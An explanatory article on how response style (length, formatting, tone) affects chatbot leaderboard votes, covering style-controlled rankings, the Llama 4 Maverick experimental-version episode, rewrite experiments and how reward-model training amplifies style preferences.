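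An instruction can also change more than intended. *Token Signatures of Code* (2026) found that Claude's programs printed much more text to the screen than those by OpenAI's o3. The researchers therefore told Claude to keep output minimal. Claude then used fewer print commands, but other coding habits also changed, and its code did not simply become more like o3's.

Findeis and colleagues measured only default styles. They accessed the models through a service for developers, so the responses probably did not reflect the instructions companies add in their own apps. Some apps also let users choose a personality. The researchers expect the defaults to remain widely used, but someone who has asked ChatGPT for short, plain answers may see little of the style shown in the table.

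### Whether users want the style

A style can make a model easy to recognize without making people prefer it. On Arena, the style axes that Dunlap and colleagues found were much better at identifying the model than at predicting the vote. For example, compliments set Gemini 2.5 Pro apart from GPT-4o more than almost any other aspect of its tone, yet their strength in the 2024 Arena votes was only 0.02.

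Some distinctive habits may put users off. GPT-5-Chat ended responses with a follow-up question much more often than GPT-4o did. Responses that ended this way tended to lose in the 2024 Arena data but win in PRISM, so the habit could help or hurt GPT-5-Chat, depending on who is using it and for what. Those votes were also on older models, whose questions may have been less useful. Testing whether people like GPT-5-Chat's questions would require votes on its own responses, both with and without a question at the end.

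## How style changes a model's place on a leaderboard

A model's style improves its rating only if the model writes differently from its opponents in a way that voters like. Length matters a lot because it varies widely between models and voters tend to choose the longer response.

For small effects, a model's rating is roughly:

rating without style control ≈ rating at equal style + 174 × style coefficient × average style difference

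The points a model gains from a style feature equal the feature's coefficient times the gap between the model's responses and its opponents', in standard deviations, times 174, which converts log-odds to points. Arena's 2024 coefficient for length was 0.249, so a model whose responses are half a standard deviation longer than its opponents' gains about 22 points, and one whose responses are half a standard deviation shorter loses about the same. If voters would like these two models equally at the same length, the wordier one is still rated about 43 points higher. The number of places between them depends on how many other models have ratings in that range.

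### Arena's first style-controlled ranking

LMSYS opened its August 2024 post on style control by asking why GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, ranked so high and Claude so low. Five models were tied for sixth place on Arena at the time. After LMSYS controlled for length and formatting, they ranked 4th, 6th, 9th, 11th and 18th.

The table shows how some of the 20 listed models ranked with different sets of controls.

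| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
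| GPT-4 (November 2023 preview) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |

The two small models fell the furthest of the five, which suggests their style had helped them keep up with larger ones. The top of the table hardly changed, and the latest version of ChatGPT-4o stayed first under every set of controls. LMSYS also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but on the overall leaderboard it rose only when formatting was the sole control.

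Controlling for formatting alone lifts Claude 3 Opus eight places, while controlling for length alone lifts it only two, even though formatting has much smaller coefficients than length in the full regression. This is probably because the formatting coefficients are larger when the regression leaves length out. If a model is one standard deviation above its opponents in lists, headers and bold text but writes responses of the same length, the formatting-only regression deducts about 37 points for its style, while the full regression deducts only 13. The formatting-only regression also raises the score of a model with plain formatting too much. Claude 3 Opus drops back from 8th to 10th once the regression includes length as well.

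Comparing only the first and last columns can also hide the effects of length and formatting. The May version of Gemini 1.5 Pro is 10th in both, but it rises to 8th when only length is controlled and falls to 13th when only formatting is controlled. It probably wrote fairly short responses with a lot of formatting, so the two corrections cancelled out.

LMSYS repeated the analysis for Arena's category of hard prompts. With both length and formatting controlled, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from 2nd into a three-way tie for 1st. Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Grok-2-mini fell from 5th to 13th. GPT-4o-mini ranked 7th with either control alone, so length and formatting both contributed to its original position. Length mattered more for Grok-2-mini, which ranked 12th with only length controlled and 8th with only formatting controlled.

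These moves are about as large as those on the overall leaderboard, so they don't suggest that style influences votes more or less when prompts are hard. Some also look larger than they are, because a small change in rating can move a model past a whole group of tied models. Claude 3 Opus, for example, shared its 7th place with six others.

### Showdown's ranking

Scale AI published a similar comparison for Showdown in September 2025, with loading time as an additional control.

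| Model | No control | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 |

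Length accounts for most of the change at the top of the leaderboard. With all the controls in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models on Showdown, lost first place to GPT-5 Chat, which finished 53 points ahead.

Controlling for loading time alone can also mislead. It drops the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th, but with all three controls the model is 3rd. Long responses take longer to load, so when the regression leaves out length, the loading-time coefficient probably includes some of the effect of length. A model that is slow because it thinks before answering then loses points as if its responses were also long.

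Responses from OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini often lacked Markdown, and Scale AI showed voters the raw output instead of instructing the models to format it. Controlling for formatting raised both models' ratings and moved o3 from 9th to 5th. But controlling for length or loading time lowered o3's rank, and with all three controls it was 9th again. The missing Markdown was partly due to how Scale AI ran the test, so style control here corrects for the setup as well as for voters' taste.

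Showdown's ranks also depend on how Scale AI counts ties. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 4th in the final ranking because three models meet that condition. Three more have higher ratings but intervals that overlap with Gemini's, so Gemini would be 7th by rating alone.

Arena has since replaced tied ranks with a unique rank for each model, based on its rating. It also gives the range of ranks that the confidence intervals allow. Its current ranks are therefore not directly comparable with those from 2024.

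### Llama 3's friendliness

A model can also stand out in ways other than length and formatting. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and its 70-billion-parameter version quickly rose to the top of Arena's English leaderboard. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) examined that version's matchups with five leading models from the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 families to find out why.

Llama won between 48% and 51% of its non-tied votes against each of them. LMSYS first checked whether repeated prompts or a few very active voters had inflated Llama's results. About 9% of the prompts were duplicates, but removing them changed no win rate by more than 1.4 percentage points. Giving every voter equal weight changed Llama's overall win rate only from 54.1% to 54.3%.

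Llama's results against the other top models were even overall but varied widely by task. It did well at brainstorming and writing but poorly at maths and translation. LMSYS also had GPT-4 Turbo count how many of seven difficulty criteria each prompt met, such as asking for a specific output or requiring technical accuracy. As the count rose, Llama's win rate against the other top models fell from the high 50s to the low 40s. Its win rate on open-ended creative prompts was around 60%.

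Llama's rank therefore depended on what Arena's visitors asked. LMSYS classed about 27% of the matchups as hard. If Llama won 42% of the votes on hard prompts and 53% on the rest, it would win 50% overall. Doubling the share of hard prompts would lower its overall win rate to 47% and its rating by about 20 points relative to these opponents, even if Llama's style and the voters' tastes stayed the same.

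To measure style, LMSYS counted a response as excited if it contained an exclamation mark, and had GPT-3.5 rate its positivity, friendliness and conversational tone from 1 to 5. Llama generally scored higher than its opponents on all four traits. The traits were also more common in the matchups it won than in those it lost, but the difference was small, particularly for positivity and friendliness.

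In one of the published examples, a user asked the models to explain entropy using only words that start with "a" or "t". Llama began "What an intriguing inquiry!" and beat GPT-4 Turbo, although neither model followed the rule. In another example, Llama's opening was just as cheerful, but it lost to Claude 3 Opus.

Even the small difference between Llama's wins and losses may not come from tone, because Llama was good at creative writing, which is often cheerful. Comparing wins and losses within one kind of task would be fairer.

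LMSYS introduced style control three months later, but its table of 20 models did not include Llama 3 70B. The controls also covered only length and formatting, so they could not have measured how much the model gained from being friendly.

### Controlling for tone

When Chen and colleagues added tone and emojis to Arena's regression in April 2025, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking. Claude 3.7, which has a more neutral tone, rose.

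The regression controlled for length and formatting as well as tone, so these changes combine the effects of all the features. Tone probably accounts for the smaller part. According to the coefficients, a model gains about 5 points from being one standard deviation above its opponents in "very positive" tone, and 41 from the same advantage in length. A model that is cheerful in nearly every response could gain more than 5 points from tone, because it would be more than one standard deviation above its opponents.

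### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. In a post quoted on Simon Willison's blog, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, announced that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on Arena, which put it in second place. The version Meta released for download was a different one.

According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version of Llama 4 ranked 5th with style control. Its rating was 1307, 110 points lower than without style control. Style control re-estimates every model's rating and can shift the whole scale, so the difference can't be attributed to the model's style alone. Arena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

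Arena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's matchups. Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the released version and had their AI annotator compare the two sets of responses. A positive strength in the table means the experimental version showed more of the trait.

| Trait | Strength |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
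| More active engagement with the user | 0.95 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| Stricter adherence to the requested output format | −0.14 |
| More formal language | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

The experimental version's response was wordier in at least 97% of pairs. The two versions of Maverick differ more in both verbosity and use of bold text than GPT-4o does from any of the ten models Findeis and colleagues compared it with. The experimental version was also somewhat worse at following the output format users asked for, so not all of the differences were matters of taste.

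Style control moved Meta's experimental version down three places, but the released version was another 27 places lower. Part of that gap may come from features that Arena's controls didn't cover, such as enthusiasm and engagement with the user. The regression also applies the same length coefficient to every model, which may not fit one with an extreme style. Meta's changes could also have improved the content of the responses.

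The released version's rank may also understate its ability. Al-Dahle said that the uneven quality people had noticed came from services that were still adjusting their installations of the model. The released version ranked 15th of 101 models when it came out, on an index of benchmark results in Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. Epoch AI, a research organization, tracks a different set of models from Arena, so the two ranks are not directly comparable. The Decoder adds that score differences between models on Arena were often marginal, so a gap of 27 places may be smaller than it looks.

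In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena blamed Meta for the confusion. It said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also promised to update its policies.

Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and had optimized this one for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Al-Dahle denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained its models on test sets. heise online points out that Arena had not specifically forbidden customized models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But the leaderboard carried no notice that the result did not apply to the model readers could download.

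In September 2025, Arena began marking scores as "preliminary" for models that developers first tested anonymously on the site and later released. The label stays until enough people have voted on the public version. It would make a similar mismatch easier to spot, but only if Arena knows which version it is serving.

### Changing the votes instead

Style control leaves every vote unchanged and estimates how much style contributed to the result. Movva and colleagues tried correcting for content by changing some votes. They selected the Arena votes in which their refusal feature was strongest, where voters had overwhelmingly chosen the less safe response over a correct refusal. They then swapped the winner and loser in each of these votes and recalculated the ratings.

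Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points, which is more than the 43 points that come with a one-standard-deviation difference in length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to turn an even matchup into one it wins 66% of the time, and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Llama 4 Maverick fell five places.

The comparison with style control isn't quite fair, because swapping a vote turns a loss into a win. Deleting the vote would have had roughly half the effect. Movva and colleagues also left out maths and coding questions, where refusals are probably less common, so the same correction would probably move the models less on Arena's full leaderboard.

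Relabelling also requires a stronger judgment than style control does. Style control estimates what the ranking would be if all responses had the same length and formatting, and readers can decide whether that ranking is useful. Swapping votes means assuming that the voters chose wrongly. That assumption is easy to defend when the request was dangerous, but harder when a model refused a harmless request that merely sounded suspicious.

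The corrections for style and for refusals probably overlap. A refusal is usually shorter than an answer, so when it loses, style control attributes part of the loss to its length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained from both corrections, and some of its rise in August 2024 may have come from offsetting the votes it lost by refusing, rather than from offsetting voters' preference for longer answers.

### What Arena's default ranking controls for now

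Arena first offered style control as an alternative view, but it is now the default for text. Arena says in its *FAQ* that it uses the Bradley-Terry model partly because it is easy to extend with features, "which we use for style control". In August 2025, Arena announced that its search leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model and presented this as an exception. The tracking site LLM Reference also labels Arena's overall text ranking of 28 October 2026 "style control, default view".

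Style control originally covered only length and formatting. Chen and colleagues planned to extend their control for tone to all categories, but the October 2026 ranking is labeled only as style-controlled. A cheerful model may therefore still have a small advantage in the default text ranking. The text regression also includes the two terms that Arena added in May 2026 for votes from converted chats.

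The search leaderboard also has these two terms, but under the August 2025 policy its default view does not adjust for style. A model that writes long, heavily formatted answers could therefore rank differently on the two leaderboards even if its answers were equally good on both.

Some of Arena's newer rankings don't rely directly on votes. Its agent leaderboard, which opened in June 2026, uses signals such as whether people download the files an agent produces and how often they ask it to try again. Arena's *Product Changelog* describes AutoEvals, a method introduced in July 2026 that ranks models using reward models based on millions of users' preferences. If those reward models learn from uncorrected votes, they will learn the voters' preference for length, and the rankings will need their own style correction.

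## Is a preference for style a bias or a sign of quality?

Style control assumes that the effect of style on votes is something to remove. Whether that is right depends on why well-formatted responses win. Formatting may sway voters whatever the content, or the responses with the best content may also tend to be the best organized. If an arrow means "affects", the two explanations look like this:

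- Bias: content → vote ← style
- Sign of quality: style ← content → vote

In the second diagram, content is a confounder. It affects both style and votes, so the two are correlated even though style has no effect on votes. The model strengths in the regression don't correct for this, because they account only for each model's average quality. If a model uses more headings when it has more to say, its best responses will also be its most formatted ones.

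Suppose model A leads model B by 0.60 in log-odds, and A's responses have one more unit of formatting on average. If the regression's style coefficient is 0.25, style control reduces A's lead to 0.35. These figures could arise whether the preference for formatting is a bias or a sign of quality.

| | Bias | Sign of quality |
|---|---|---|
| A's real lead in content | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Extra lead from A's formatting | 0.25 | 0 |
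| A's lead in the ordinary ratings | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Style coefficient | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A's lead after style control | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A's share of votes without its extra formatting | 59% | 65% |

If the preference for formatting is a bias, style control recovers A's real lead. If formatting is instead a sign of quality, voters ignored it, but responses with one more unit of it were typically better by 0.25. Style control then removes about 43 points that A earned by writing better responses. The existing votes fit both explanations equally well, so telling them apart requires removing the formatting and collecting new votes. The result would match one of the two shares in the last row.

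Formatting could affect votes for a good reason, as when numbered steps make instructions easier to follow. So an experiment showing that formatting changes votes doesn't prove bias. Researchers would also need to know whether the formatting helped the reader.

### The compar:IA study

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 votes from compar:IA, the French government's arena. They used French conversations in which the voter picked a winner, and measured only the text visible at the time of the vote.

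They first fitted a version of style control with five formatting features, then added length and several measures of language. One of these was vocabulary variety, the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, which keeps the measure from falling automatically as a response gets longer. The table shows how much the odds of winning change when a response is one standard deviation ahead on a feature, holding the strengths of 116 models constant.

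| Feature | Formatting only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | +16.8% |

These effects are small for any one vote. In an otherwise even matchup, 11% higher odds mean winning 52.6% of the time, and 16.8% higher odds mean winning 53.9%. Readability and average sentence length had no clear effect.

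Zilinskas and colleagues consider the results for bold text and vocabulary variety the most stable, because these changed least when they varied the analysis. Vocabulary variety may partly reflect content, since a response that covers more specific points will usually need a wider range of words.

Without controlling for model strength, the figure for bold text would have been +29.1% instead of +11.0%, so most of the raw link between bold text and winning comes from differences between models rather than between responses from the same model.

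Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. With all the features included, it raised the odds by 15.8% when people voted after one message and by 3.1% when they voted after several. The effect of vocabulary variety hardly changed, at 16.2% and 13.7%. Voters may rely on visible cues until they have seen more of what the models can do. But users decide whether to continue, and those who do may have different tasks or goals.

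The effects on single votes are small, but they add up in the rankings. Controlling for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. On compar:IA's own leaderboard, where style control is on by default, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th in July 2026. If the correction is mistaken, it could distort the ranking as much as the bias it is meant to remove.

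### Why the votes fit both explanations

To see which explanation fits better, Zilinskas and colleagues first compared each model's rating with its average use of bold text, lists and headers. The correlation was 0.60 before style control and 0.46 after. The remaining correlation suggests that models people like for other reasons also format more, as the quality explanation predicts. But it would also remain if formatting were a bias and the regression had corrected for only part of it.

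They then divided the models into three tiers by rating. Bold text raised the odds of winning by 20.3% in the bottom tier and 13.5% in the top one. Weak models may gain more from looking organized, but the same votes also determined each model's tier.

A model's average formatting has a correlation of −0.98 with the change in its rating after style control. This follows almost automatically from the method, which subtracts the most points from the models that format the most, so it is not strong evidence that formatting had inflated the ratings. In the example above, A loses 0.25 under both explanations. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore treat the correlation only as confirmation that the adjustment works as designed.

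They also looked at votes between models that swap rank after controlling for formatting, so that the ordinary ratings predict one winner and the controlled ratings predict the other. There were 7,273 such votes, or 5.3% of the total. The winning response had more formatting in 51.6% of them, and the losing response had more in 40.9%. Again, this would happen whether voters were rewarding the formatting or the content that came with it.

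Controlling for formatting slightly lowered the vote-based ranking's agreement with all seven outside benchmarks that had enough models in common. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation across 38 models fell from 0.72 to 0.70, and to 0.64 with all the features controlled. If style control mainly removed bias, agreement should have risen, because these benchmarks don't depend on votes.

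This is weak evidence that style control removes some real quality. None of the seven declines from formatting control was statistically significant, and the benchmarks share many models, so the seven results are not independent. The benchmarks also measure skills such as advanced maths, which may matter little to someone who wants help with a cover letter. The 38 models included neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium, both of which moved a long way on the live leaderboard.

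Another approach is to measure quality and add it to the regression. Fradkin and colleagues did this for Arena with an AI judge's accuracy scores, and users still preferred longer responses on average. The scores seem meaningful for whole models, since the Epoch index explains 70% of their variation. But accuracy is only part of quality, because a longer response can be more complete without being more accurate. The judge may also give tidy responses higher scores.

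Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that their data can't separate the two explanations. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side and running experiments in which an arena randomly varies the formatting of the same content.

### Rewriting a response twice

In such an experiment, a language model could rewrite a response to change one feature, and people could choose between the two versions. But language models tend to change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever they asked it to change.

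Their solution is to rewrite the response twice. To measure the effect of friendliness, for example, they would start with a neutral response and take three steps:

1. Ask the language model to make the response friendlier and change nothing else.
2. Ask it to make the friendlier version neutral again.
3. Compare the two rewrites, and ignore the original.

The effect of friendliness is then:

average of [score(friendlier rewrite) − score(neutral rewrite)]

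The language model has rewritten both versions, so neither has typos, and any general polish it adds should cancel out. Reber and colleagues designed the method for scores from reward models, but it works the same way with human votes.

The researchers tested the two-rewrite method on film reviews, using a feature that shouldn't matter: whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. A reward model scored one of these −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. A second rewrite started with a vowel again and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an estimated effect of zero. Across all the reviews, the error from using a single rewrite grew as the researchers added more typos,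 while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

The proof that the method works assumes that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature. The first assumption is reasonable for typos but less so for length, since a language model may add new points when it lengthens a response and delete existing ones when it shortens it.

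### What people choose when one feature changes

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to make 100 response pairs for each of several features. The prompts for length, structure and jargon were questions from Chatbot Arena. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the result.

People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs and the version with more jargon in 20.9%. They were about evenly split on whether a response should agree more with the user. But they chose the more structured version nearly 90% of the time.

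The result for length is the opposite of what Arena votes suggest. The researchers had told GPT-4o to make the response longer but change nothing else, so the extra words added little. People seem to dislike padding, so at least part of Arena voters' preference for length is probably a preference for what longer responses contain. If so, style control removes some credit for real quality when it corrects for length. However, the people in this experiment had to write a reason for each choice, and Arena voters may read less carefully.

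Existing votes can be misleading about whether people like jargon. In a sample of 2,500 existing pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response contained jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. But when they added jargon to a response, that response usually lost. Jargon probably appears more often in responses that people like for other reasons. The two comparisons also used different prompts and raters, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

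Structure is different, because people preferred it even when the researchers tried to keep the content the same. This suggests that structure directly affects votes, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The published instruction for removing structure is identical to the one for removing flattery, probably because of a copying error, so it is unclear how the researchers made the less structured versions. In Soumik's much smaller test, people chose Markdown over plain prose only 57% of the time.

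Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) tested tone in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*. They took replies to people who had asked Reddit whether they were in the wrong. All the replies said yes. Language models rewrote them to be more receptive, for example by acknowledging the person's point of view, while keeping the verdict and almost the same length. The researchers then asked 200 participants to compare the originals with the rewrites.

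The more receptive versions of replies written by people scored 1.5 points higher on a seven-point quality scale. For replies written by AI models, the gain was only 0.13 points. The AI replies were already more receptive, which may explain part of the difference. Fluency may explain another part, because Isley and colleagues rewrote each reply only once, and a language model probably improved the fluency of the Reddit comments as well as their tone. Double rewriting is meant to solve this problem. The smaller figure is the better guide to how much a more receptive tone would help a chatbot.

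Even participants who thought the person asking was in the wrong preferred the receptive versions. They also expected that person to be more likely to listen to advice written that way. If they are right, a receptive tone makes the advice more useful, and preferring it is not a bias. But the experiment did not measure whether anyone listened.

### Why it is hard to change only one feature

*Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured what else changes in a model's responses when a developer asks for a particular style. It used 13 common style instructions from research papers, such as "friendly", "professional" and "empathetic". Eight models responded to the same messages with and without each instruction, at about the same length, and an AI judge compared the responses on all 13 styles.

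Asking for one style usually changed other stylistic features too. If an instruction had no effect on another feature, the styled response would win half of the comparisons on that feature. On average, the win rate was 16.6 percentage points away from 50%. In everyday conversations, asking for friendliness made responses less professional for six of the eight models. Llama 3.1 8B's friendly responses seemed more professional than its neutral ones only 37.6% of the time.

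Some of these changes also affect content. The friendly responses contained more words like "wonderful", but also more reassurance, offers of help and follow-up questions. If people preferred them, it would be hard to know whether they liked the tone or the added content.

Rewriting twice would not remove this problem. Making a response friendlier may make it less professional, and making it less friendly may make it more professional. This side effect depends on the direction of the rewrite, so it doesn't cancel out as a corrected typo does.

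In 16 cases where asking for one style had clearly affected another, Cho and colleagues added a second instruction to counteract the side effect. On average, the win rate for the affected style moved 28.5 points in the intended direction, but the win rate for the requested style fell by 13.5 points. These results depend on a single AI judge, which may score friendliness and professionalism as near opposites. The models also wrote new responses instead of editing existing ones, and editing might cause fewer side effects.

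Asking a model to change its tone can also change its opinion. Isley and colleagues measured whether models blamed a person less when that person told the story. On their scale, 0.5 means the narrator made no difference. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.47 by default but 0.56 when the researchers told it to be more receptive, so the instruction made it more lenient towards the user. When they had it write its usual response first and then revise only the tone, it scored 0.48. Revising the style of an existing response while keeping its content fixed is therefore a better basis for an experiment than asking for a new response in a different style.

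Formatting is the easiest feature to change on its own, because a program can remove bold text and headers without changing the words. An arena could do this to a random half of its responses and compare the results. Zilinskas and colleagues propose essentially this experiment.

### Planted errors

Another way to separate style from content is to damage the content on purpose. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 versions, made up of six kinds of answer at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The basic kind was correct, and the others contained factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar.

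The judges were 377 American crowdworkers, 20 experts with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and two AI models, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Wu and Aji published the paper at a conference in January 2025, but they ran the experiment in 2023, and both AI judges are several generations old.

The table shows by how many points each change lowered the judges' rating, compared with the basic version.

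| Change | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 17 | 25 | 67 | 55 |
| Several minor factual errors | 59 | 138 | 276 | 138 |
| Several major factual errors | 66 | 270 | 621 | 341 |
| Half the length | 121 | 133 | 386 | 268 |
| Spelling mistakes | 50 | 24 | 269 | 194 |
| Bad grammar | 76 | 54 | 711 | 416 |

Wu and Aji conclude that judges rate answers with factual errors above answers that are too short or ungrammatical. This is true of the crowdworkers, who rated even answers with several major errors higher. One such answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress.

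It is only partly true of the AI judges, which penalized major errors more than brevity but less than bad grammar. The experts penalized major errors by far the most, though their figures are less precise because they judged only 200 pairs.

Halving an answer also removes information, so the penalty for short answers isn't purely about style. Grammar is a better test, and the crowdworkers still penalized grammatical errors slightly more than major factual errors. They probably missed many of the factual errors rather than forgiving them, and raters who don't check facts have little besides style to judge by. When Wu and Aji asked them to judge accuracy alone, short answers with major factual errors scored 955 and short correct answers scored 963.

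### Whether style helps the reader

The clearest sign of bias would be a feature that makes wrong answers as persuasive as right ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) describes an experiment in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is compatible with the finding that people reject padding, because people may trust a long answer when they see it alone but prefer a shorter version when they can compare the two.

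*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding an explanation made people rely more on a model's answer, which helped them when the answer was right and misled them when it was wrong.

The evidence on structure is more favourable. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies, with more than 12,000 participants in total, that tested learning materials with cues such as headings and emphasized text. On average, these cues helped people remember the material and apply it to new problems. The studies didn't test chatbot responses, but they suggest that people have good reason to prefer a well-organized answer if it is correct.

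## What happens when models are trained on these preferences

A model trained on votes can learn the voters' preference for a style, whether that preference is a bias or a sign of quality. Developers usually start by training a reward model to predict the votes. They then have a language model write responses, score these with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

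The reward model learns from responses and raters' votes, but the data doesn't include the raters' reasons. If longer responses tend to win, length helps the model predict votes, even if raters only cared about the extra information. It may then give a high score to a long response that contains no extra information.

### Why a small preference can become a large habit

Suppose bold text adds 0.25 to a response's score, which corresponds to raters choosing the bold version over the plain one 56% of the time. The reward model would still score the bold version higher every time, so training would always push toward bold text.

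Developers usually limit this with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Training then tries to maximize:

average score − λ × distance from the original model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of different responses have changed. If training continued until no further improvement was possible, the new probability of each response would be proportional to:

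original probability × e^(score / λ)

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, set λ to 0.04 in their main experiments. At that setting, a bonus of 0.25 for bold text multiplies the odds of bold text by e^6.25, or about 518. If 10% of the original model's responses contain bold text, the share rises to 98%. With the stronger penalty also tested, a λ of 0.12, the share rises to 47%. This calculation assumes that nothing else affects the score, and real training stops well before these levels. Still, a 56% preference in the votes can lead to a much larger change in how a model writes.

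Style is also easier to change than substance, as Zhang, Xiong and colleagues point out. A model can add bold text to any answer, but it can't easily correct an answer to a question that is too hard for it.

### Early evidence on length

Singhal and colleagues trained Llama 7B with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to questions. Stack uses upvotes on technical answers as a measure of preference. RLCD contains pairs of AI-written responses, in which the worse response comes from a prompt that asks for an unhelpful one.

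| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and the reward model's score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training (tokens) | 100 / 230 | 203 / 257 | 59 / 94 |
| Share of the gain in score that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the original model after normal training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
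| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, raters preferred the longer response only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the reward model's scores depended heavily on length. Singhal and colleagues examined the model's training and found that its predictions remained uncertain for most pairs. When its predictions were confident, they usually favoured the longer response, even when they were wrong.

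To see what training had improved besides length, "A Long Way to Go" grouped responses into 20-token length bands and compared those from before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, almost none of the gain in score remained. More of it remained on Stack, where responses were already close to the length limit before training and had little room to grow.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded responses only for being close to a target length, such as 156 tokens on WebGPT. The resulting models beat the original model about as often as the normally trained ones did. AI judges decided these comparisons, and the researchers warn that such judges may themselves favour longer responses.

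But a preference for length doesn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons. The longest of eight responses from the original model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48%. Training on length must therefore have changed something else that the judges liked. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the original model discouraged repetition, so the model learned to write longer responses by being more descriptive.

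### How little data it takes to teach a preference for bold text

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested how many biased pairs it takes to change a reward model. They started with pairs from UltraFeedback and removed those with bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs in which the responses were the same except that the preferred one had bold text or a list. They tested the reward model on the pairs they had given GPT-4 Turbo, in which the responses also differed only in that formatting.

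| Share of biased pairs added | Win rate with bold text | Win rate with a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before filtering, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. These pairs were unusually effective because only the formatting could explain the preference, and nothing in the filtered data contradicted it. In an ordinary dataset, some bold responses lose, and other differences between responses could also explain the preferences. The experiment therefore shows how easily a reward model can learn a format preference, but not how many ordinary votes it would take.

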